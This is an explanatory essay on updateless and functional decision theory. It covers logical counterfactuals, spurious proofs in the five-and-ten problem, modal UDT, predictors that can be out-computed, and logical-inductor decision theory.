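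Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, consider it unrealistic for a powerful agent to choose a whole policy, covering everything it will ever do, in one big computation. An agent with two possible answers to each of 300 inputs has 2^300 policies, as many as there are assignments to the formula behind the $40 ticket. They prefer the version of updateless decision theory that chooses one act at a time, although they show how it can fail. In their example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing for a mixture. Suppose its credence that it pressed green the first time is c, regardless of what it presses now. Then pressing green is worth 10c dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − c) dollars, so it presses red whenever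 c is below 1/3.

### Pocket calculators

Eliezer Yudkowsky was developing a similar theory, timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), he sums it up as choosing as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out. He wrote it after Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky admitted that he assumed a "magic module" for reasoning about impossible worlds, but argued that this weakness wasn't specific to his theory, because anyone who reasons about pocket calculators needs the same module.

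Suppose someone types 3 + 3 into a calculator without knowing the answer, and the screen shows 6. They can describe what they have learned as a fact of arithmetic, as a fact about what circuits of this design do, or merely as the fact that 3 + 3 is even. From each description they can predict something about what other calculators will show, and if they reason soundly, these predictions will never contradict each other. Yudkowsky used this example to answer critics who asked which other computations an agent should count as "the same" as its own. In his view, the agent can leave that question open and only has to work out what else follows from its having a certain output, as it would if it learned what one of two other programs had returned.

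He later imagined one calculator on Mars and another on Venus. An observer might know the complete physical state of both and still not know what they will display, while being confident that the displays will match. Physical uncertainty can't explain these credences, because none is left. Faulty calculators are a stronger example. Suppose each is right nine times in ten, and the observer starts out thinking that 17 and 18 are equally likely and the only possible answers. Two calculators then show 17 and a third shows 18. The probability of these displays is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the answer is 17 and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it is 18, so 17 is nine times as likely. The observer treats the correct answer as a hidden cause of all three displays, much as a doctor treats an illness as the cause of symptoms.

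This shows that inferring one program's output from another's is an ordinary problem, which a CDT agent may also have to solve. But someone who reads a calculator has observed its output, whereas a UDT agent supposes that it has a certain output while it is still working out what to return. That supposition is false for every option except the one it ends up choosing.

Yudkowsky granted that this raises difficulties that calculators don't. For example, if an agent can only approximate the calculation it is meant to do, it isn't clear whether it should suppose something about the ideal calculation or the approximation. He found another problem harder to dismiss, and said he noticed it only after reading the computer scientist Gary Drescher.

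### Supposing a choice without learning from it

Suppose an agent can choose any of seven actions, A1 to A7, and the value of each is its number. The agent knows it always picks the best action. While considering A6, it could reason: "Suppose I choose A6. I know another action is worth 7, and I always choose the best. So A6 must be worth at least 7."

This inference would be sensible if the agent had already learned what it chose. If it lost its memory and a reliable witness reported that it had chosen A6, it should conclude that it had found A6 to be the best option. But the inference can't help it decide, because it could make the same inference about any action. Philosophers draw a similar distinction with the Kennedy assassination. If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but it doesn't follow that if Oswald *hadn't* shot him, someone else would have.

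The mistake could be expensive for an agent offered the $40 ticket on a 3-SAT formula. Suppose its credence that the formula is satisfiable is 0.01, and it knows that it is a careful program that usually buys only after finding a satisfying assignment. Its credence that the formula is satisfiable, *given* that it returns "buy", might then be 0.95. It calculates an expected profit of 0.95 × $100 − $40 = $55, so it buys without looking for an assignment. But the ticket is worth only 0.01 × $100 = $1, so the agent loses $39 on average. If it knew it was buying for this reason, it would no longer treat "buy" as evidence that the formula is satisfiable, but then it would have no reason to buy.

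Dai replied to the seven-action example that S isn't programmed to reason this way. To evaluate A6, S puts "return A6" in place of itself in the world-program, runs that program and gets 6. Dai added that this assumes the mathematical intuition works that way. When the world contains a predictor, S can't merely replace one call to S with an answer. It has to use the claim "S returns A6" to draw conclusions about the predictor, without also concluding that A6 is better than A7.

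Dai was willing to allow part of that inference. If another agent very like S is about to make the same decision, then when S supposes that it chooses A6, it should predict that the other agent will too. He proposed that S assume "A6 is best" while predicting what happens, then discard the assumption before calculating the utility of the result. Yudkowsky suggested two other remedies, though he had no formal theory of either. The agent could keep its conclusions about what other machines do separate from its conclusions about its own reasons. Or it could order mathematical facts like causes and effects, with "A2 is better than A1" before "the agent returns A2", so that changing its output would not change the comparison.

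### Whether the standard problems need any of this

Newcomb's problem and the related Parfit's hitchhiker seem to have good updateless solutions that don't mention mathematical uncertainty. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives figures for the hitchhiker. An agent is stranded in the desert, and dying there would be as bad for it as losing $1 million. A driver who detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy will take it to the city, but only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Once safely in the city, CDT and EDT agents see no reason to pay. Choosing the better policy takes only two lines of arithmetic. An agent with a policy of paying loses an average of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990, while one with a policy of not paying loses 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

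When asked in a later discussion where logical uncertainty comes in, Dai answered that UDT needs it to define "I make this decision." He interpreted that phrase as a logical statement that certain source code outputs a certain action or policy. An agent can condition on such a statement only if it has credences about mathematics. Dai thought the alternative, treating "I" as a basic term in the agent's description of the world, would cause all kinds of problems.

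Another participant pointed out that such a statement leads to the contradiction that a CDT agent meets when it knows its own code. If the agent is going to choose A, "the agent chooses B" is inconsistent, yet the agent has to evaluate B before it can reject it. Demski and colleagues avoid this by treating "I do B" as a sentence in the agent's internal language. The sentence is neither a contradiction nor a tautology to an agent that hasn't yet worked out its policy. The agent still knows something about its own outputs, and LessWrong's entry on UDT compares it to a person who knows they are unlikely to walk straight into a wall.

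A third reply was to concede that one can state UDT in ordinary game theory and solve many problems, including the hitchhiker, if one takes for granted what the agent is and where it appears in the problem. That seems right, but this approach stops working in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma between two programs, where each program gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Let a be the probability that the other program cooperates if this one does, and b the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. The expected payoff is 2a for cooperating and 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b for defecting, so the agent should cooperate if a exceeds b by more than 0.5.

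If the agent is told that the two programs match nine times in ten, then a is 0.9, b is 0.1, and it doesn't need a theory of logical uncertainty. But if it receives only the other program's source code, 10,000 lines that look nothing like its own, then whether the other program's output depends on its own is a mathematical question, and no rule of game theory gives a and b. A record of how the other program has played against similar opponents would help, but the agent would still have to judge whether it resembled those opponents in the ways that matter. In the standard problems, the agent is told how accurate the predictor is, so it doesn't have to estimate a and b itself.

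*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) supports a similar division. In its treatment of Newcomb's problem, an updateless version of CDT also takes one box, because the physical model already includes the influence of the agent's policy on the prediction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, the agent has to treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own, and the paper concludes that this would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. One early contributor to the discussion of UDT thought that how two programs are correlated and what probability to give P ≠ NP were the same type of question, and that one theory should answer both. Another doubted that probability was the right tool for either.

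### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Functional decision theory, the successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, also tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this means reasoning about impossibilities, and they call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), asks why they take on this problem when the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this situation". That claim is contingent, because there are possible agents who choose A.

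Yudkowsky and Soares had considered something similar, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, f, instead of its actual one, d. They objected that Newcomb's predictor predicts d. For the prediction to match the choice, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating d as if it behaved like f, which brings back the impossible supposition.

This objection seems to fail if the predictor scans whoever enters the room, because an agent that had been running f would have had f scanned, and nobody has to imagine d doing anything unusual. The objection works better when the predictor studied a published copy of d years ago, or when the agent has a twin with which it shares no history. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. If the human calculator had been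 a different kind of machine, the alien one would still show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. An agent that uses Schwarz's supposition and has a twin like that expects its own choice to make no difference to what the twin does, so it defects. Schwarz wouldn't object, since he thinks defecting against one's twin is rational. But someone who adopted UDT to cooperate with such a twin can't use his alternative.

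His alternative also requires the agent to set aside some of what it knows. If it knows that it is running S, then "I am the kind of agent who returns A" implies that S returns A, which is the same claim about its own output. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they never let their agent doubt which theory it follows.

He has three worries about supposing a mathematical falsehood. First, when mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the agent's function recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would imply every statement, including both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million. Second, an agent that remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic while accepting something they refute no longer has coherent probabilities. Third, it isn't clear what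 else would change under the supposition. If the function had a different output in this problem, it might also have a different output in others, and the agent might then choose an act here because of its benefits elsewhere.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. People reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. This reply doesn't help with the third worry, but it is a reasonable answer to the first two for an agent that hasn't yet worked out its own output, because that agent hasn't derived the contradiction either.

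Schwarz gives a case where it matters how far the supposition reaches. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and he knows that having one would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he values existing even if he is miserable. The theory therefore recommends having a child, and its followers end up with much worse lives than CDT agents in the same position. UDT gives the same advice provided that father and son have the same input, or at least inputs that lead to the same answer, because the father's decision is then another place in the world where the son's program runs.

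### Conditioning and intervening

Dai and the functional decision theorists agree that the agent should reason from an own-output claim, but they use the claim differently. Dai has the agent condition on it, as an EDT agent conditions on an act, so P_Y(E) is the agent's credence in the histories E given that S returns Y. Functional decision theorists have the agent intervene on it in a causal graph. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes a graph in which arrows lead from a node for the decision function's output to the agent's action and to the predictor's prediction. Setting the output therefore changes both, whereas a CDT agent sets only the action and leaves the prediction unchanged.

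The graph is supposed to separate real dependence from coincidence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's color. In a standard test case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The functional decision theorist smokes because no arrow leads from the decision function to the lesion. An agent that conditions on the statement "this program, given this input, returns 'smoke'" will also smoke, but only if, under its prior, that statement is not evidence that it has the lesion.

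Dai prefers conditioning because it is simpler and he knows of no compelling argument for the graphs, though he grants that his version has unsolved problems and welcomes work on the alternative. One problem is that conditioning on a claim with a credence of 0 is undefined, so an agent that becomes certain it won't return B can no longer work out what returning B would lead to.

Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) introduces a case that tests both methods. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Let D be the claim that the agent takes only the large box if it sees $1 million there, and let E be the claim that a certain remote digit of pi is zero. The agent gives E a credence of 0.1. An infallible predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of D and E is true (D xor E). If the large box is empty, the agent takes both boxes.

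| Policy on seeing the million | Digit is zero (0.1) | Digit is not zero (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Large box empty: $1,000 | Large box full: $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | Large box full: $1,001,000 | Large box empty: $1,000 |

A policy of taking one box is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,100, and a policy of taking both is worth 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $101,000. Dai's version of the case adds a prize of $1 billion if the digit is zero. The prize should make no difference to the choice, since nobody can choose a digit of pi.

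But suppose the agent sees the million and concludes that exactly one of D and E is true. If it takes both boxes, D is false, so E must be true, and it wins the billion. If it takes one box, D is true, so E is false, and it doesn't. Under Yudkowsky's definition, one computation depends on another if supposing the second one's output lets the agent infer something new about the first. The digit of pi therefore depends on the agent's choice, and the agent takes both boxes to make the digit zero. Drescher's answer is to imagine many agents, each with its own digit. The digit is zero for about a tenth of the agents who take one box and about a tenth of those who take both, but about nine-tenths of those who take one box find the million, compared with about a tenth of those who take both.

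Intervening gives the right result if arrows run from the choice to D, and from D and E to the contents of the box. Changing the choice then changes D and the contents, but not the digit. Drescher asked what justifies drawing the arrows that way, since the agent can infer the contents from D and E, but can equally infer E from D and the contents. Yudkowsky conceded that D is ultimately as fixed as E, so changing either makes the model inconsistent. He proposed that whenever an agent observes something that already depends physically on its choice, it should place the observation downstream of the choice instead of treating it as a bare mathematical fact.

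The rule also handles another of his cases. Omega truthfully tells an agent that it will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma as Agent X, which might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. An agent that conditions on this report expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and some participants in the discussion thought it should cooperate. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the agent treats the writing on the paper as fixed whatever it chooses, so if X is the paper, the agent defects and gets 1 instead of the 0 it would get by cooperating.

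Drescher doubted that anyone could separate observed facts from proved ones so neatly. Someone who reads on a screen that an automatic theorem prover has proved a conjecture learns mathematics by observation. Conversely, the predictor could keep the agent's eyes closed and tell it that the box will contain the million, presenting this as a theorem about the program that runs the universe.

Dai's method avoids the trap without any arrows. A UDT agent treats the sight of the million as an input and considers what would happen if S returned "both boxes" on that input. Its prior still gives the digit a one in ten chance of being zero, so the billion adds the same $100 million in expected value to both policies, and the agent takes one box. This works as long as the prior treats the digit and the agent's output as unrelated. If the agent had added "exactly one of D and E is true" to its prior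 after somebody proved it, conditioning on "both boxes" would make the digit certain to be zero, and the agent would take both. To avoid the trap in Drescher's case, a UDT agent must avoid updating on some theorems as well as on what it sees.

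## Can proofs take the place of probabilities?

Dai left the agent's credences about mathematics to a subroutine that nobody has specified, and perhaps the agent can do without them. If it can prove "my program returns A implies that the world-program returns utility U", it already knows what to expect from A. Vladimir Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, turned this idea into an algorithm that anyone could write in an ordinary programming language:

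1. Search all proofs up to a maximum length, and collect every theorem of the form "the agent returns A implies that the world returns U".
2. Find the collected theorem with the highest U.
3. Return the A in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world-program runs the agent once to fill the opaque box and again to work out the payout. If the agent returns "one box", both runs give that answer, so the box holds $1,000,000 and the agent receives it. If the agent returns "both", the box is empty and the payout is $1,000. Each of these conditionals has a short proof, because proving it doesn't require analyzing the agent's code. The agent finds both proofs and takes one box without using any credences.

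The agent also doesn't need to be told where it appears in the world. If the predictor runs a differently written program that provably returns the same answer as the agent, the agent can still prove the same two implications, with slightly longer proofs.

These theorems use "if" in the logician's sense, in which "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. When an agent takes one box, "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000" is therefore true, and so is "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1 billion". Something must stop the agent from proving the second statement. Slepnev answers that an agent that proved it would take both boxes and receive $1,000, so the axioms would have proved something false.

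The agent is protected from smaller errors in the same way. Suppose it could prove two different payoffs for taking both boxes. One act can't have two payoffs, so it could prove that it doesn't take both boxes. From that it could prove any payoff for taking both, including one above $1 million. It would then take both, so it would have proved something false. If the axioms prove only truths, this can't happen, and the agent finds only the sensible theorem for each act.

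This argument assumes that the search is long enough to find all these proofs but too short to find the proof that traces the agent's whole run and shows what it returns. Slepnev later complained that the limit on the search was "a magic constant" that nobody could derive from the world-program. An agent that instead stops as soon as it has proved one payoff for each act loses the protection, because it may stop at a wrong payoff.

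### Five dollars or ten

The standard example of this failure is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In a version from Demski and Garrabrant, the agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five.

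The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for whole numbers, and to similar systems. Löb proved that if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA also proves P. PA therefore proves this if-then statement only for sentences that it can prove anyway, although mathematicians trust PA's proofs and would accept the statement for every sentence.

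The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and add "P is false" to the axioms. The enlarged system can prove that PA doesn't prove P. But if PA doesn't prove P, then adding "P is false" creates no contradiction, so the enlarged system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must then be inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to PA creates a contradiction, PA proves P.

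Now let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five and gets $5. The first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten. The second half of P is therefore true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
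4. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the code of the agent and the world, so PA can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Proofs like this are called spurious proofs. They are valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on it. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent with a shorter search would have found nothing and taken the ten. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees the payoff.

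Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example is slightly rigged, because the agent treats the two bills differently. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that treats them alike. The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given sentence is provable. For each bill it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Then it takes the bill with the higher recorded payoff.

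Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that taking the five gets it $5 and a proof that taking the ten gets it $0. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, PA would also prove "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0". The agent would then record $5 for the five and $0 for the ten, and wouldn't take the ten. PA can prove that this follows, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent takes the five. If the agent instead tries $10 first for both bills, it takes the ten. The first result depends on the agent knowing its own search order, since otherwise PA couldn't infer "the agent records $0" from "there is a proof".

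A bad order of proofs can arise by accident. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, first constructs a malicious proof-finder that hands the agent a valid proof in favour of the five, then describes how the same thing could happen without one. Suppose the world-program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The natural proof that the ten is worth $10 has to follow the calculation, but the spurious proof can skip it. An agent that starts with short proofs, which seems a harmless way to save time, may then find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payment of $0 instead, the agent might take the five for the same bad reason, but the choice would be correct.

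### Doing whatever one proves one will not do

Vladimir Nesov found a repair that looks perverse. If the agent ever proves that it won't do something, it does it immediately. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, builds this into an agent that can ask its oracle about any sentence, with no limit on the length of the proof:

1. If the axioms prove that the agent doesn't return A, for some action A, return A.
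2. Otherwise, for each action A, find a utility U such that the axioms prove "the agent returns A implies that the world returns U".
3. Return the action with the highest U.

Step 1 is known as playing chicken with the universe. In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" directly from the world's code. If PA also proved "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0", it would also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. Step 1 would then make the agent take the ten, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So if everything PA proves is true, the spurious proof doesn't exist. The earlier argument from Löb's theorem fails because "PA proves that the agent doesn't take the ten" no longer leads to "the agent doesn't take the ten".

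In Newcomb's problem, the rule excludes every payoff except $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent takes one box. An outside observer who trusts the axioms can work this out, but the agent can't prove it from its own axioms, because a proof that it takes one box would also prove that it doesn't take both, which would trigger step 1. The agent never triggers step 1, but the step makes its choice unprovable from those axioms, even though the world is deterministic and the agent has the complete code.

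The repair assumes that the axioms prove only truths, that the agent has the oracle (which no computer could provide), and that the axioms can prove a payoff for each action. Slepnev tells the agent to "break down and cry" if any action lacks a provable payoff.

Readers of Slepnev's post suggested less strange repairs. One was to reject an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that its "if" clause is false. Slepnev answered that a proof's length depends on how the formal system is written, so a few malicious changes to it could alter the agent's choice. Another was to suppose that the agent has a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is ruled out. But then the random actions of the agent in the room and the copy that the predictor runs would have to match. If they are independent, a random decision to take one box gives the agent no evidence about the prediction.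 A CDT agent has the same problem if it attributes such a decision to a malfunction of its own machine.

Benson-Tilsen shows that something like Nesov's rule is unavoidable for the agents he studies. If a designer knows only which actions and payoffs are possible, the agent is guaranteed the best result only if its search tries the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as playing chicken, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, the agent would record the highest payoff for that action.

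He isn't entirely happy with this rule. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and it might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities, for which the counterpart of a spurious proof is a credence of 0 in one of their own options.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Later versions drop the explicit rule and rely on the search order. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) describes an agent that ranks outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, the agent checks each action for a proof in PA that the action leads to that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. If it never finds such a proof, it takes a default action. Against its own copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it finds no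 proof that either move yields 3. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

This agent may still prove some spurious implications. In the five-and-ten problem, it might prove that taking the five yields $10, but only if it is going to take the ten anyway. A spurious proof can't make it choose a worse outcome, because if it provably doesn't take an action, then that action provably leads to the best outcome, and the agent would take it or another action that leads to the best outcome.

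The protection works only for an agent that is examining itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine using the same procedure to advise a program that always returns "low". The payoff is 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". PA proves that the program doesn't return "medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium".

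Agents like this have a compact description in provability logic, a branch of logic with a symbol □ for "PA proves that". In the simplest case, from cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, A stands for "the agent acts", O stands for the outcome it wants, and the agent is defined by

A ↔ □(A → O)

The agent acts if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that acting leads to O, the outcome it wants. If O is "the agent acts", it acts, and if O is "the agent doesn't act", it doesn't, so it gets what it wants in both cases. The full version, modal UDT, has several actions and ranked outcomes. The world's formulas may refer to the agent's action directly, but the agent's formulas may refer to the world only inside the provability operator □, since the world can run the agent but the agent can only prove things about the world. A practical advantage is that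 an ordinary computer can work out what a modal agent does, although running the agent itself would take an oracle.

cousin_it calls a problem fair if PA proves, for each action, that it leads to some outcome. Modal UDT then gets the best outcome it can prove, but that may not be the best one available. Suppose the five always pays $5, and the ten pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it pays $0. PA's theorems are true, so anyone who takes the ten gets $10. But modal UDT takes the five. By another argument from Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the ten only if PA proves that it doesn't. PA therefore also proves that taking the ten pays $0. The habit that protects the agent from spurious proofs has given it a false picture of what would happen if it took the ten.

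An optimality theorem for modal UDT excludes such cases with a stricter condition. It applies to a decision problem if:

- there are finitely many actions and finitely many ranked outcomes;
- formulas of provability logic specify when the agent gets each outcome, and it provably gets exactly one;
- provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome.

For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs from PA plus φ. Under the third condition, each action has one fixed outcome, so let φ be the sentence listing those outcomes. The agent can then prove what the best action leads to. It can't prove that any action leads to something better, because it would then take that action and get less than it had proved it would, which means it would have proved a falsehood from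 true axioms.

*A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes a world that shows why the agent may need φ. Option 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and option 2 pays 5. The agent takes option 1 only if PA proves that doing so pays 10. If the agent did take option 1, PA would have proved this and could also verify that the agent took it, so PA would have proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0. The agent therefore takes option 2 and gets 5, although nearly every mathematician would expect option 1 to pay 10. With "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, the agent takes option 1. Statements of this kind are enough for every problem that the theorem covers, though some problems need a longer chain, in which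 the next statement is that PA plus "PA is consistent" is also consistent.

By the theorem, each problem has a suitable φ, but no single φ works for all of them. For any modal agent, we can construct a world that computes the agent's action there, then pays $5 for that action and $10 for any other. The payoff depends only on the action, yet this agent always gets $5. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the $10, but it gets only $5 in the world built the same way around its own action. Whoever picks φ must also know that it is true, which is a judgement about unproved mathematics.

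### An agent that out-computes its predictor

In Newcomb's problem, it usually makes no difference whether the predictor simulates the agent or reasons about it in general terms. *Explanations for Less Wrong articles that you didn’t understand*, a 2014 discussion thread, credits Gary Drescher with the earliest known case where the method matters. In Drescher's case, the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it knows that the agent follows UDT and how much computing power the agent has. The agent can simulate the predictor in full.

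The agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast. It now assigns a credence of 0 or 1 to each possible forecast, and supposing that its own program returns "one box" doesn't change that. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without following the simulation, so it leaves out the $1 million and the agent gets $1,000. A less powerful agent that couldn't finish the simulation might still be able to prove that the forecast will match its choice. It would then take one box and get $1 million.

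The UDT agent takes both boxes because its calculation has removed the link between its choice and the forecast. A CDT agent also takes both, but it would do so regardless of how much it had computed.

The same thing happens to agents that rely on proofs. Suppose the predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA's theorems are true. It fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box. The agent has an oracle for provability in PA and searches for provable payoffs from the highest down. Because the predictor's search is finite, whether the box is full is provable in PA. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If the box is empty, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the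 predictor leaves the box empty.

With the searches swapped, the predictor searches all proofs from PA, and the agent searches proofs from ZFC up to a sufficiently large fixed length. The agent's run is finite, so PA can prove what the agent returns. ZFC proves that the prediction will be correct, and therefore that the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. The agent proves that taking one box pays $1 million and finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box. The earlier agent got only $1,000 because it could follow the predictor's search to the end. Greater mathematical knowledge doesn't explain its loss, since this agent has stronger axioms and does better.

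The losing agent in the formal version may have an excuse, because PA can't prove ZFC consistent and so the agent has no proof that the predictor's forecasts are reliable. But Drescher's agent could know that the predictor is reliable and would still take both boxes.

The optimality theorem doesn't apply here, because two programs that both take one box can get different payoffs if the predictor can follow the reasoning of only one of them. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the approach's developers called Drescher's case slightly "unfair" and said they had no good account of such problems. But the case is much less unfair than a game that rewards agents for choosing in alphabetical order. The predictor is only trying to forecast what the agent will do, and anyone predicting the behaviour of something cleverer than themselves must rely on general reasoning of this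 kind.

The agent would do better if it didn't compute the forecast, or computed it and ignored the result. But it can't always do this, since a player who can simulate an opponent in rock-paper-scissors should do so and win every round. The agent would have to judge in advance which calculations to act on, and neither Dai's formula nor the proof-based algorithms provide a way to do that. They select the agent's output but treat how it does mathematics as fixed. Even if the agent proved that using any proof above a certain length would leave it with at most $1,000, its algorithm would still use the longer proofs it found.

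### Consequences that are only likely

Ordinary chance is a fairly small obstacle for proof-based agents. Soares and Fallenstein point out that their algorithm has trouble in random environments because it looks for a proof that an action leads to one definite outcome. In a comment on cousin_it's post, Abram Demski suggested letting the "outcome" be an expected value. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega simply runs the agent, the agent can prove the average value of each policy, using a credence of 1/2 about the coin.

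Uncertainty about mathematics is much harder to handle. With an oracle, the agent offered the $40 ticket on a 3-SAT formula can ask whether the formula is satisfiable, so it avoids the problem limited agents face. Without an oracle, it may find no proof of what the ticket pays. Demski proposed that an agent that can't prove exact values could look for lower bounds instead. The agent can prove that buying the ticket loses at most $40 and that refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. It would refuse even if 700 of the last 1,000 formulas from the same supplier had been satisfiable, which would make the ticket worth about $70.

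A proof-based agent would also take both boxes from any predictor whose program was too complicated for it to analyse. The most it could prove is that taking one box pays at least $0 and taking both pays at least $1,000, and a record of a thousand correct forecasts wouldn't change either bound. So UDT can do without probabilities over mathematics when the agent can prove what each of its policies leads to. To take one box from such a predictor, the agent needs to assign a probability that its own program and the predictor's will give matching answers.

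## Can a method for learning mathematics tell an agent how to act?

Logical induction assigns probabilities to statements about programs, including the agent's own, so an agent that can't prove what its actions lead to could use these probabilities instead. For each action a, it calculates its expected utility if "my program returns a" is true, then returns the action with the highest expected utility. The simulated betting market that produces the probabilities replaces the "mathematical intuition subroutine" that Dai left unspecified.

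The agent calculates its credence in X given Y with the usual ratio, P(X and Y) / P(Y). Suppose a share in "the agent takes the ten" costs 2 cents, and a share in "the agent takes the ten and gets $10" costs 1.5 cents. Then the market's credence that the agent gets $10, given that it takes the ten, is 0.75. A trader can bet on this conditional at zero net cost by buying one share in the longer statement and selling three-quarters of a share in the shorter one. If the agent takes the ten, the trader gains 25 cents if the agent gets $10 and loses 75 cents if it doesn't. If the agent takes the five, both shares are worthless and the bet is void.

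Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning preserves the logical induction criterion, meaning that the market's prices given Y satisfy the criterion for the axioms with Y added. If the axioms refute Y, the theorem guarantees nothing, because no world is consistent with the enlarged axioms and so any prices satisfy the criterion. This is a problem for an agent that evaluates each action a by conditioning on "My program returns a", because the axioms refute that statement for every action the agent doesn't take.

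### A wealthy trader and the five-dollar bill

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes an agent that uses a logical inductor's market to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill every day. The agent takes the five if the market's expected payoff is higher given "the agent takes the five" than given "the agent takes the ten", and otherwise takes the ten. With some markets that satisfy the logical induction criterion, the agent settles on the five forever.

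Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Each day it bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the five and $0 if it takes the ten, and no other trader can afford to move the prices back. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the five. The trader's bets about the five are accurate, and its bets about the ten are void because the agent didn't take the ten, so it loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. A rival that correctly bets that the ten is worth $10 never gets richer, because its bets are void too.

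The proof-based agent that took the five had a similar problem, but in this simple case the market is easier to repair. Sam Eisenstat pointed out in a comment on the post that the agent would choose correctly if the market's prices followed elementary logic and every proved statement were priced at $1. The statement "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10" is provable from the world's code, so the wealthy trader couldn't hold the conditional price down. The example stands in for harder cases, in which the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalise from experience, such as when it faces a complicated predictor that has made a thousand correct forecasts.

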